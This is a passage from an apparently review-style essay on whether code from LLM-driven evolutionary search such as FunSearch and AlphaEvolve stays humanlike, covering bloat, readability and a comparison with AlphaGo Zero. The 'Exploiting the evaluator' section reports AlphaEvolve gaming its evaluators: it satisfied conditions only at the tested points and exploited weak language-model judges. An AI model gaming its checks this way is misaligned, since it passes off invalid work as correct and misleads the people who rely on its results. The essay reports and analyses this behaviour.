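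Insertions are also safer than deletions. Inserting a large block of code into a useless section does no harm, but deleting a large block is likely to remove some useful code. Surviving offspring have therefore gained more code, on average, than they have lost.

Programs may also grow because of *crossover*, which swaps branches between two programs. Crossover doesn't change the average size of programs, but it produces many tiny ones, which usually score badly. Selection removes these, which raises the average size of the programs that remain. Finally, there are many more long programs than short ones with any given behaviour, so even random drift among equally good programs tends to make them longer.

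*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much useless code one such search accumulated. The search evolved optimizers, the routines that adjust a neural network's weights during training. It started from AdamW, a standard optimizer designed by people, and used no language model. Each mutation randomly inserted, deleted or altered a statement. The search allowed statements that had no effect on the output, because when a change needs several new statements, some of them do nothing until the others are added.

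By the end of five searches of 300,000 programs each, an average of 69.8% of the programs' statements were redundant. Removing them cut the programs to about a third of their length.

The best program was still odd after this clean-up. To get a number's sign, it divided the number by the square root of its square. It also stored a hyperbolic cosine in a variable that the next call overwrote before using. Chen and colleagues simplified this program into the Lion optimizer, whose published code calls a sign function instead. *AutoML-Zero* (2020), an earlier project that evolved machine-learning algorithms from scratch, likewise prints its best raw program beside a version from which automatic analysis removed the redundant instructions.

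The search for Lion began with clean human code, so a human starting point is not enough to keep evolved programs humanlike. But 70% is not a fair estimate of what FunSearch would produce if random mutation replaced its language model. In the Lion search, software detected and skipped redundant statements, so they added no running time. FunSearch's time limit and its preference for short parents would both limit such code.

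### Growth in searches with a language model

Programs still grow in searches that use a language model, even though the model doesn't edit code at random and padding's protection against random damage should therefore matter much less.

*Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed code from several existing systems to study how programs change during such searches. One system, LLaMEA, keeps a single parent program and asks the model for one new version at a time. Another, Evolution of Heuristics, keeps four parents and produces 20 offspring per round. The tasks were to find the minimum of functions whose formulas are hidden, pack items into bins as they arrive, and find short routes through a set of cities.

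The number of tokens in the code tended to increase during LLaMEA's runs, especially with GPT-4o. Van Stein and colleagues graph this growth but don't give an average rate.

Some of this extra code may have been useful, since more complex programs tended to score higher on the hidden-function and bin-packing tasks. This evidence is weak, though, because programs written later in a successful search are usually both longer and better, which alone would produce the correlation. On the route-finding task, the code also became more complex as the search went on, even though simpler programs tended to score higher, so selection by score probably did not cause that growth.

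The same analysis found that different models have different coding styles. Van Stein and colleagues measured 26 properties of each program and drew a map that puts programs with similar measurements close together. Programs by GPT-3.5, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o occupied different regions. Separate LLaMEA runs also mostly stayed apart, whereas runs of a random search that wrote every program without a parent overlapped somewhat. We would expect this if each line of descent passes on its own stylistic quirks. The mapping method can exaggerate the gaps between groups, so the map is better evidence that the styles differ than of how much they differ. It also includes no human programs, so it can't show whether any of the models' styles is humanlike.

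*LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured bloat more directly by running searches with and without a method to control it. The system evolves the rules that a genetic programming search uses to choose which programs become parents. It scores each rule by running searches with it on four datasets and measuring how well the resulting formulas fit. Each experiment kept a population of 20 rules for 20 generations, with GPT-4.1 Mini or GPT-5 Mini writing the code.

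The control method adds an instruction to the prompt to stay within a line limit, which was 30 lines in the experiments. It also penalizes a rule during selection if another rule scores at least as well with no more lines, and the penalty is greater if their code is similar. Blank lines and comments don't count as lines.

Some of the prompts also included advice on what makes a good selection rule. The table gives median results over three runs, all without a separate feature that matches parents with complementary strengths.

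| Model | Advice in prompt | Lines with control | Lines without control | Score with control | Score without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Yes | 43 | 80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | No | 41 | 222 (one run) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Yes | 50 | 124 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 Mini | No | 36 | 211 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Without control, the code was about two to six times as long but scored almost the same, which is bloat in the strict sense.

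The exact ratios are uncertain. The 124-line figure has a reported spread of 64 lines, and only one of the 222-line runs finished within 24 hours. Removing the control also changed how rules survived in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. But all four comparisons show a difference in the same direction, and the median length stayed above the 30-line limit even with the control on. Evidently, a language model doesn't keep its programs short by default, and doesn't reliably do so even when instructed to.

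One likely cause is the way the system asks for new code. For most new rules, the prompt contains two parent rules and asks for an improved rule that combines their strengths. The easiest way to do that is to keep parts of both. Testing this explanation would require running the same prompts without selecting by score and recording the code's length at every step.

Advice about good selection rules also made the uncontrolled code much shorter. The advice favoured small formulas rather than short rules, although its recommendation to process whole arrays at once may have saved some lines. Knowledge of the subject may therefore limit length indirectly, by giving the model a clearer idea of what the code should do.

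### Agents that extend their own code

Searches like these usually evolve one function or one file. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) studies larger programs that have to gain new features. It has 36 problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for text, and later stages add support for other programming languages and more complex patterns. At each stage, a coding agent receives the new requirements and its own earlier code, but not its earlier conversation.

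Agents never see the hidden tests or the quality measurements, and their code goes on to the next stage even if it fails. The benchmark therefore doesn't select code by score, which makes it closer to the grid-language chains than to FunSearch. Unlike those chains, it requires new features at every stage, so the code has to grow somewhat.

The first measure of quality is *structural erosion*, which is high when a few complicated functions contain most of a program's logic. It relies on *cyclomatic complexity*, the number of independent paths through a function. A function with no branches has a complexity of 1, and each simple condition adds 1. Every function receives a mass:

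mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of total mass in functions with complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one 100-line function with complexity 12 and four 25-line functions with complexity 3. The large function has a mass of 12 × 10 = 120, and each small one has a mass of 3 × 5 = 15. Erosion is then 120 out of 180, or about 0.67.

The other measure, *verbosity*, is the share of lines that either duplicate the structure of other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

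Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 to 23.7. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages. The model wrote a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options and never wrote a shared function for them.

Orlanski and colleagues then applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each project's history. This comparison has a named body of human work and a named measure, which most of the other experiments lack.

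| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 (median) |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 (median) |

On these measures the agents' code isn't humanlike. Only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the agents' average. Part of the gap in verbosity may come from the measure, since the researchers based the 137 patterns partly on wasteful code they had seen agents write. The erosion measure doesn't use those patterns, and the agents' average erosion was still twice the human average.

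The difference in rates is harder to interpret, because an agent's step adds a whole new set of features, while a human project's step is one commit, which may be a small fix. Larger steps could produce a larger change per step even if people and agents wrote equally clean code. The direction of change is still informative. Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects.

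Asking for better code improved its initial quality. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, and another required a written plan first. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human level. But quality usually still declined at about the same rate. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the same list, whose code improved between the first stage and the last.

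GPT-5.5 wrote cleaner code with the list, but it passed all the tests at only 9.2% of the stages, compared with 14.8% with the plain prompt. GPT-5.3 Codex's pass rate didn't fall, so cleaner code isn't always less correct. If an evaluator had been choosing among GPT-5.5's programs, however, it could have favoured the messier ones without measuring style.

The benefit of such prompts may also depend on the task. In *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review that includes new experiments, Kadam tested quality prompts on 2026 models. With a single call to the model, the prompts increased the number of problems that automatic code analysers reported, and barely changed complexity or the ratings given by other language models. Repeatedly revising code to satisfy an analyser reduced the number of reported problems but lowered the code's rating from a language-model judge. Better results on one automatic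 measure therefore don't show that code has become more readable, let alone more humanlike.

### Local habits and overall size

Orlanski and colleagues also found that, as the programs developed, structural duplication increased by 96%, while the density of lines that matched the wasteful-code patterns increased by only 0.3%. The main change was that the agents repeated more of their own code. They wrote individual lines in much the same way at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that a model's prior keeps this property stable.

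Most of the grid-language chains were similarly stable, with the model changing small details inside a familiar template. In both experiments, the prior and the instructions together seem to preserve local idiom and common templates over many rewrites. It is less certain that these habits are humanlike, because an agent can be consistently more verbose than people.

Nothing comparable seems to constrain a program's total size or architecture. A prior over individual edits can allow both to drift far from human practice, because each edit can look normal by itself. An edit that adds 5% to a program would be unremarkable in any human project, but 50 such edits make the program more than 11 times as long. If a file already handles six options with nearly identical branches, adding a seventh option with its own branch is a natural continuation. A human programmer might do the same, but eventually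 someone usually gets tired of the repetition and reorganizes the code. To keep a program humanlike, a model would have to reproduce those occasional reorganizations as well as the ordinary edits.

Better models may do this more often. Kadam found that code maintainability rose with capability across thirteen current models. In Zhang and colleagues' searches, however, programs stayed short because of an explicit control on length.

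This evidence mostly leaves out names and comments, which should be among the properties least connected to the score. The grid language has neither. Zhang and colleagues excluded comments from their line counts, and they chose to count lines partly because long variable names hardly affect the count. The published programs are a better source for these properties.

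## Case reports: the programs FunSearch and AlphaEvolve published

FunSearch's published programs are poor evidence of how the language model names variables and writes comments. Romera-Paredes and colleagues edited the functions in their supplement to make them easier to read, removing unused lines, renaming some variables and adding comments. Readers therefore can't tell whether a clear name in one of these functions came from the language model or a researcher.

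The logic of the functions should be closer to what the model wrote, so the programs are still worth examining.

### How FunSearch produced them

FunSearch's language model was Codey, which Google built on its PaLM 2 models and trained further on code. In the cap set problem, the search began with a priority function that returned 0 for every vector, and then repeated these steps:

1. Pick one of ten separate populations of programs, called islands, at random.
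2. Group the island's programs into clusters with identical scores on every test input. Draw two clusters, favouring high scores, and take one program from each, favouring short ones.
3. Put the two programs in a prompt and have Codey write four alternatives for the next version.
4. Run each new program for up to 30 seconds with 2 GB of memory. Store the valid ones in the same island.

Every four hours, the system also emptied the five islands whose best programs scored lowest. It restarted each with a copy of the best program from a surviving island. All later programs on a restarted island descended from that copy and could inherit its quirks of style.

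The researchers wrote the function's header, its one-line description and the names of its arguments, so every published cap set function takes a vector called "el" and a dimension called "n".

We can calculate how strongly FunSearch favoured each property from the probability of drawing a cluster, which is proportional to exp(score/T). The temperature T starts at 0.1, falls as the island fills, and then resets. If the score is the number of vectors in one set, one extra vector makes a cluster e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be drawn, even at the highest temperature.

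The preference for short programs is far weaker and applies only within a cluster. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their formula as favouring shorter programs, but as printed it favours longer ones, because it divides by a negative number. If the intended formula divides by the length of the longest program in the cluster, the shortest program is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to be chosen as the longest. A preference of this size could still matter over many rounds. The skeleton also helped keep programs short, because the model had to write only one small function.

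### The cap set of 512 vectors

Only four of 140 FunSearch runs found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions. To understand the set, the researchers looked at its vectors in the order the program had added them, which showed a pattern that would have been hidden in an unordered list. The first 128 had no zeros, the next 256 had exactly four nonzero entries, and the last 128 had five.

There are 2⁸ = 256 vectors of length 8 with no zeros, so the set contained exactly half of them. The evolved priority function contained a clue to which half. With positions numbered from 0 to 7, a vector's priority depended heavily on whether its entries matched at positions 1 and 7, at 2 and 6, and at 3 and 5. The researchers called each match a *reflection* and found that the vectors with no zeros in the set were exactly those with at least two reflections.

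The count is consistent with this rule. When every entry is 1 or 2, each pair matches half the time, which gives eight equally common patterns of matches and mismatches. Four of those patterns have at least two matches, so half of the 256 vectors satisfy the rule.

Reflections explained only part of the choice among the remaining 384 vectors. The researchers analysed those vectors directly and added lists of the positions where zeros could occur and some further conditions. They then wrote a new program that builds the set from these rules. The clean construction in the paper is therefore human work based on hints from the evolved program. The researchers also introduced the term "reflections" after reading the equality tests in the code.

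The finished construction resembles the Hill cap, a set of 112 vectors in six dimensions that mathematicians have known since the 1970s. Both constructions select vectors without zeros by counting reflections, then add vectors whose nonzero entries occur in listed positions. The constructed object is therefore similar to a specific piece of human mathematics, but large cap sets may tend to have this structure whether a person or a program finds them. The two programs also resemble each other, but this isn't evidence about Codey's style, because the researchers wrote the code for the Hill cap themselves and tidied the code for the new set.

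### How reading a program led to better bounds

The best evidence that readable programs are useful in practice comes from *admissible sets*, which are collections of vectors that specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones in higher dimensions. They give lower bounds on the cap set *capacity*, the number C such that the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ.

FunSearch found a full-size admissible set of vectors, each with 12 entries, seven of them nonzero. Its priority function looped over the 12 positions. Apart from looking up the vector's entries, it used only the remainder of each position number after division by 4. It therefore treated positions 0, 4 and 8 alike, and did the same within each of the other three groups of three. Rotating the entries within any group left a vector's priority unchanged.

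This didn't guarantee that the set had the same symmetry, because the skeleton skips high-priority vectors that break the rules. The researchers checked the set directly and found that it was symmetric. They then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets, which made the search space much smaller and let them try more dimensions.

| Admissible set | Vectors | Lower bound on capacity |
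|---|---|---|
| Best result before FunSearch | – | 2.2180 |
| 12 entries, 7 nonzero | 792 | 2.2184 |
| 15 entries, 10 nonzero, symmetric | 3,003 | 2.2195 |
| 21 entries, 15 nonzero, symmetric | 43,596 | 2.2200 |
| 24 entries, 17 nonzero, symmetric | 237,984 | 2.2202 |

The gap to the best known upper bound, 2.756, is still large. But most of the improvement came after the researchers had read the program, and the pattern would have been much harder to notice in a list of 792 vectors.

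However, the program that made the symmetry easiest to notice was not a product of the original score. After finding the first function, Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran FunSearch on it again with a score meant to make it more interpretable:

score = (vectors in the set) − 0.000001 × (vectors left out of the set despite outranking one of its members)

They thought a priority function would be easier to interpret if it described the set closely and relied less on the skeleton to reject bad vectors. There are 3¹² = 531,441 possible vectors, so the penalty can never exceed about 0.53, which is less than the drop in score from losing one vector. The extra term therefore only affects the choice between programs whose sets are equally large, which the original score did not distinguish.

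The new function was longer, with nine conditions instead of four, but it showed more clearly which positions the program treated together. The researchers had already begun to notice interesting features in the first function, so some of the readability that helped them was unscored. We can't say whether they would have found the symmetry without the second function.

### The missing comparison with random mutation

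Three of the five runs on the 12-entry problem found a full-size set. All three sets were symmetric, although fewer than 1% of full-size sets are, so something in FunSearch evidently favours symmetry. The cause could be the prior that the language model learned from human text, or it could be that a short loop treats many positions alike, which would produce symmetry whoever wrote the loop.

Replacing Codey with random mutation would help separate these explanations, and the researchers ran such a baseline. Each random mutation inserted a new variable that held the result of an arithmetic operation or a common numerical function. It also deleted existing operations with a probability of 10%, and sometimes changed their type or inputs. The researchers tuned these mutations so that they could reproduce some of FunSearch's best programs, but kept finding operations they had to add by hand.

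Codey found the full set of 3,003 vectors for the 15-entry problem in two of five runs. StarCoder, an openly available language model for code, found large sets but never the full one. The random-mutation baseline always fell at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs.

So a model that has learned from human code is much better at finding high-scoring programs. We can't learn anything about symmetry from the experiment, though, because the skeleton for the 15-entry problem already restricted the search to symmetric sets. The researchers also compared only scores, not programs. To test the claim about the prior directly, researchers could run both proposers on the 12-entry problem, with the same preference for short parents, and print the programs without edits.

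Another baseline sampled only from the initial prompt, without feeding better programs back, and never found the full 15-entry set. FunSearch's discoveries therefore depended on long chains of revisions, so the strict limit on what a single large draw can produce doesn't apply to them.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe the language model used little context about the problem. They describe it as a source of varied, syntactically correct programs with occasional good ideas.

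### Programs that people can read but not explain

Many of the functions in the supplement are less helpful than the ones the researchers analysed. The function behind the 43,596-vector set computes five quantities named y, z, p, u and v, and adds up long products of them. It also sets a variable called "coeff" to 0 and never changes it, so the final term, which is multiplied by the square of "coeff", is always zero. This code remained despite the preference for short programs and the researchers' removal of unused lines. Although a language model wrote it, it looks much like code left over from random mutation.

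Short functions can be just as hard to understand. One function of a few lines matches the best known results for five versions of a problem about cycle graphs. It multiplies the vector's entries by successive powers of two, sums them, takes a remainder, and then adds a weighted combination of three entries. Romera-Paredes and colleagues call the program surprisingly simple but suggest that mathematicians analyse it further, so its simplicity evidently wasn't enough for them to see why it works.

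The bin-packing programs raise the same problem. In *online bin packing*, a heuristic must choose a bin for each item without knowing which items come next. A common rule, best fit, picks the bin where the item leaves the least space. FunSearch started from this rule and evolved better heuristics for two kinds of test data.

The best heuristic for one dataset is a series of conditions on the space left after packing. A gap of at most 2 gets a priority of 4, a gap of at most 3 gets 3, and the values fall to 0.9 before rising again to 0.99. Three neighbouring conditions all return 0.98, so two of them are redundant. Overall, the heuristic gives higher priority to a very tight fit, and otherwise to leaving enough room for another item. This strategy makes sense because items in this dataset have a size of at least 20, so a gap of 15 is wasted space.

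The best heuristic for the other kind of data has only four lines of working code and is much harder to justify. It combines squares of the bins' capacities with the item's size, flips the sign of some results, and then subtracts the previous bin's score in the list from each bin's score. A programmer can follow every operation, but it's far from obvious why a bin's priority should depend on its neighbour.

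Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, analysed FunSearch's bin-packing heuristics to test the claim that its programs tend to be interpretable. They concluded that people can read the code but that the heuristics remain largely opaque, even to specialists. They also derived simpler algorithms for the same kinds of data.

The programs still use ordinary Python idioms, so the criticism doesn't rule out an effect of the prior. But it limits what we can infer from those idioms, because a program can use them even when its overall method has no explanation that a specialist would recognize.

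### The scheduling rule in Google's data centres

AlphaEvolve's best-known practical result is a rule for assigning computing jobs to machines. A badly chosen machine may run out of memory while much of its processing power is still free, and no other job can then use that power. For each machine that could take the job, the rule computes c, the share of the machine's free processing power that the job would need, and m, the share of its free memory. The score is

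−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Google's scheduler sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to other objectives. Suppose a job would take 20% of the free processing power and 20% of the free memory on one machine, but 10% and 40% on another. The first machine scores −2.4 and the second −4.75, so the first ranks higher. The two ratios lower the score when these percentages differ, which helps prevent a machine from running out of one resource while the other goes unused.

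Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources across Google's fleet. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, it reported that the rule had been in production for over a year. The team preferred the rule to deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network would have made the decisions, because the rule performed better and its code was easy for engineers to interpret, debug, predict and deploy.

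These are good reasons to prefer a formula to a neural network, but they apply to any short formula, including one produced by random mutation. The rule also evolved from the heuristic Google was already using, so it may have inherited part of its form from human engineers. Its variable names are readable but slightly misleading. In the code, c and m are named "residuals", which normally means what is left over, but they measure what the job would use.

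Other results from the same project suggest that legibility depends heavily on the language that engineers ask AlphaEvolve to edit. In one task, it removed unnecessary bits from a circuit written in Verilog. Chip designers could check the change directly because Verilog is the standard language of hardware engineers. In another task, it made an important computation 32% faster by editing compiler-generated code, in a format meant for debugging rather than for developers to edit.

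### Constructions for every size

Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small *Kakeya sets*, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in a space where all arithmetic is modulo a prime p. They used its generalizer mode, in which one program must work for every size, and the evaluator averaged each program's performance over many large primes.

In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction that works whenever p leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 4. It has

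p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points, which is 53 of the 125 available points when p is 5. The set has an explicit description in terms of squares modulo p, and slightly improves on the previous best bound. Deep Think, a reasoning system from Google, proved the formula, and another system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into a formal one in Lean.

After simple changes of variable, AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction matched a published human construction exactly outside one three-dimensional part of the space, and was similar inside that part. The researchers had not given AlphaEvolve the publication. This is some of the best evidence that the mathematical content of a discovery can be humanlike in the strict sense, because both the human work and how the two constructions agree are known.

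It isn't clear that the prior caused the agreement. The model may have learned the published construction during training, or at least learned to try squares modulo p in problems like this. But squares modulo p may also be the natural way to build a small Kakeya set, in which case a good enough search would find them without human examples.

Georgiev and colleagues report that, in their experience, AlphaEvolve excels at finding the right combination of standard ideas for constructions already within reach of current mathematics. They consider it the wrong tool for problems that need new insights. A prior learned from human text would produce this pattern, but so would a search that makes only small improvements.

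Generalizer mode doesn't always produce a construction that people can easily understand. For the related problem of Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve's first construction in three dimensions used complicated surfaces of high degree, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. Starting from this construction, the mathematicians simplified the approach by hand, using surfaces of lower degree and some probabilistic ideas, and obtained a better bound than any previously known.

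### Human influence through the prompt

Human influence can also enter these searches through the prompt, independently of pretraining. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed much better for users with expertise in the problem, and that it retained the gist of their advice.

In one experiment on two-dimensional Nikodym sets, AlphaEvolve had no hints and found only constructions much worse than the best known one. The researchers reran the experiment and gave it the size known to be possible, but not a way to build a set that small. It immediately found much better constructions and eventually matched that size up to minor terms.

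Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both accounts can be true, because a first attempt can be quick to prepare even if the best formulation takes months to find. But when people have guided a search for months, a result that looks human may get much of its form from them.

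### Exploiting the evaluator

Georgiev and colleagues also saw AlphaEvolve exploit loopholes in its evaluators, which they call a "cheating phenomenon". Some loopholes arose because evaluators checked a condition only approximately. For example, a problem may require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at a finite number of points. A candidate can then score well by dipping below zero between those points. Other loopholes arose because evaluators relied on cheap and unreliable language models.

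The evaluator did not score the function's behaviour between the test points, though no mathematician would knowingly accept a solution that broke the rule there. Training on human text did not reliably prevent such violations. This agrees with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about competing attributes, because breaking the rule between test points allows a higher score. Habits learned from human text are therefore not a safe substitute for a correct evaluator.

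Georgiev and colleagues' remedy was to design better evaluators. Once an evaluator checks the full condition, the property is no longer unscored.

### Readable code with an unreadable result

In search mode, each new program starts from the best object found so far, so the final object is often produced by several specialized programs run in sequence. The last program may explain only the final improvement.

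AlphaEvolve's work on matrix multiplication, a problem that the self-play system AlphaTensor had also tackled, shows how much the code and the object can differ. The aim was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that needs 48, one fewer than the previous best. The method consists of 48 terms, each with three lists of 16 coefficients, for a total of 2,304.

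Novikov and colleagues print the changes that AlphaEvolve made to the search program over 15 mutations. Many of the names are descriptive, such as "soft_clip" and "discretization_loss", and most new blocks have a comment that gives their purpose, such as adding noise "to help with exploration". A programmer could quickly learn from this code how the search works. But the code contains no explanation of why the 2,304 coefficients the search found multiply matrices correctly, so verifying the method requires checking the coefficients.

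Even the tidy coefficients had an explicit cause. The evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, and the prompt included a request for solutions close to such values. AlphaEvolve then added a penalty for other values to the program.

The comments in this code also show that readability doesn't guarantee accuracy. According to one comment, the program starts with a smaller scale, and according to the next, it increases the scale slightly, but the code beneath them multiplies the scale by 0.2. The second comment may be left over from an earlier version. Elsewhere, a function replaces randomly chosen values with random noise, but it uses the same random key to choose the values and generate the noise, so the two aren't independent.

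A person tidying the program for publication would probably have fixed the conflicting comments, which suggests that the model wrote these names and comments. If so, they are better evidence of its prior than FunSearch's edited functions. They support the claim that the prior keeps code conventional and readable on the surface. It is less certain that they are humanlike, since a comment above nearly every block may be more typical of language models than of people who write numerical code.

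### Asking for simplicity explicitly

People who need readable programs often don't rely on the language model's prior alone. FunSearch, for example, has an interpretability term, and AlphaEvolve has an optional simplicity grade. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted interpretable programs that worked for all sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve its previous best solutions only for small sizes. This seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

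Some uses of length or complexity in these systems don't favour simple code. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* names MAP-Elites as one method AlphaEvolve may use to maintain diversity. MAP-Elites groups programs by properties such as length and keeps the best in each group. A long program then competes mainly with other long programs, so this method can preserve long code as well as short code.

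Other researchers have built simplicity into their own searches. DiSciPLE, a system that uses a language model and evolution to write programs that explain scientific data, includes a separate simplification step. A 2026 study of how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors used AlphaEvolve with an explicit measure of code complexity called *Halstead effort*. This measure counts a program's operators, such as plus signs, and its operands, such as variables and constants. It multiplies an estimate of the program's size by an estimate of its difficulty:

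effort = N log₂(η) × (η₁/2) × (N₂/η₂)

N is the total number of operators and operands, and η is the number of distinct ones. The difficulty estimate uses the numbers of distinct operators (η₁), total operands (N₂) and distinct operands (η₂). A program that repeats the same few variables in many different operations therefore gets a high value.

These additions suggest that the prior often doesn't make programs simple enough for their users. The programs may still be humanlike, because a scientist may want a model of behaviour that is much simpler than ordinary human code. Halstead effort also leaves names and comments largely unscored, since it doesn't change after deleting every comment or replacing a clear variable name with a meaningless one not used elsewhere in the program. A search that uses this measure could therefore still provide evidence about the prior's effect on names and comments,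 if the researchers published its programs unedited.

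## Comparison systems: learning without human examples

A system trained without human examples has no human habits to copy, so its unscored choices could in principle take any form. The usual examples are AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, and AlphaZero, a more general version that also plays chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Neither learned from human games, but much of what they learned is familiar to human players, which complicates the contrast with language models.

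### How self-play replaces human examples

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, along with a value that estimates who will win. The network starts with random weights, so its first games are close to random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training loop:

1. In each position of a game against itself, the program simulates 1,600 possible continuations, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.
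2. It plays a move that the simulations tried often.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those of the search, and its values are closer to the actual results.
5. The new version takes over if it wins more than 55% of 400 games against the current best one.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone. Training the network to copy the search therefore improves the network, which makes the next search stronger.

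The network's move probabilities do much the same job as the language model's prior in FunSearch. When the search decides which move to simulate next, it adds a bonus to each move's estimated value:

bonus = k × P × √(total simulations) / (1 + simulations of this move)

P is the network's probability for the move and k is a constant. Suppose k is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations from a position. An untried move with a probability of 40% gets a bonus of 4, while an untried move with a probability of 1% gets only 0.1. If 39 of the 100 simulations had already tried the 40% move, its bonus would also be 0.1. AlphaGo Zero therefore has a prior, but it comes from its own earlier searches.

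Training minimizes the following quantity, summed over many positions:

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the game's result z, which is +1 or −1, with the network's predicted value v. The second compares the search's move probabilities π with the network's own probabilities p. The third, a regularizer, keeps the network's weights θ small, which has no obvious connection with how people play. No term refers to human moves, and all the training data comes from self-play.

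People supplied the rules, the scoring method, the grid layout of the network's input and the knowledge that a rotated or reflected Go board is equivalent to the original. AlphaZero learned chess and shogi in a similar way. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero therefore depended much more on its network's evaluation of each position.

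Comparison with FunSearch is limited because almost anything about a Go move can affect who wins, whereas renaming a variable in a FunSearch program doesn't change the size of the cap set. The margin of victory comes closest to an unscored property, because a win by half a point gets the same reward as a win by fifty, but a bigger lead still makes the win safer until the game is decided. If AlphaGo Zero plays a move that no professional would, the move may simply be better, in which case it wouldn't be evidence of what happens to unscored properties.

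### Two Go networks with the same design

Before AlphaGo Zero, versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of human games (DeepMind, 2017). To find out what human games contribute, Silver and colleagues trained a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves in games from KGS, an online Go server. They then measured how often each network's most probable move matched the professional's move in a separate collection of professional games.

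| Network | Training | Matched the professional's move |
|---|---|---|
| 20 blocks | Human games, 3 days | 54.3% |
| 20 blocks | Self-play, 3 days | 49.0% |
| 40 blocks | Self-play, 40 days | 51.3% |

The self-play program was nevertheless much stronger, and defeated the human-trained one within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a strategy qualitatively different from human play.

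This comparison is the closest to a controlled test of human data in these systems, and it supports the claim only modestly. Training on human games raised agreement with professionals by 5.3 percentage points, but a network trained without any human games still matched the professional's move almost half the time, on a board with 361 points. The larger self-play network matched even more often. Because it was also trained for longer, we can't say whether size or training time helped, but long training without human data evidently didn't move its play steadily away from that of professionals.

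The average may understate how much the networks differ in positions where players have a real choice. Suppose, as an invented example, that 40% of positions have an obvious reply that both 20-block networks always find. In the remaining positions, the human-trained network would match the professional 23.8% of the time and the self-play network only 15%. Scoring those positions separately would measure style much better.

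Silver and colleagues also compared how well the networks predicted the winners of professional games, but their text contradicts their table. They write that the human-trained network predicted better, yet the table lists a larger error for it (0.207) than for the self-play network of the same size (0.177).

Another program, AlphaGo Master, could have been used to test whether reinforcement learning gradually removes human influence, because it trained on human games before using the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. However, the comparison of move predictions omits Master. If Master had matched professionals' moves much more often than AlphaGo Zero did, that would have been good evidence that the influence of human games can survive a long period of self-play. Master lost 89 of 100 games to the 40-block AlphaGo Zero, but it also used hand-designed features, so human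 data may not be the reason it was weaker.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of human Go knowledge, but in a different order, and then moved beyond some of it. During training, it found several corner sequences, called *joseki*, that are common in professional play. After 47 hours, its most frequent corner sequence was one that professionals also use, but it later switched to a previously unknown variation. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only late in training.

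### Human chess concepts without human games

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero's chess network. They defined each concept as a function that assigns a number to a position. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Others, such as king safety and mobility, came from Stockfish's evaluation of a position.

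The researchers fed positions from human games into AlphaZero and recorded the 16,384 numbers that each layer of the network produced. They fitted a linear formula to predict the concept from those numbers, with a penalty that made the formula use only a few of them. They measured the fit with r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a formula that always predicts the average. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training, but it was above 0.75 after ten layers in networks with at least 64,000 steps of training.

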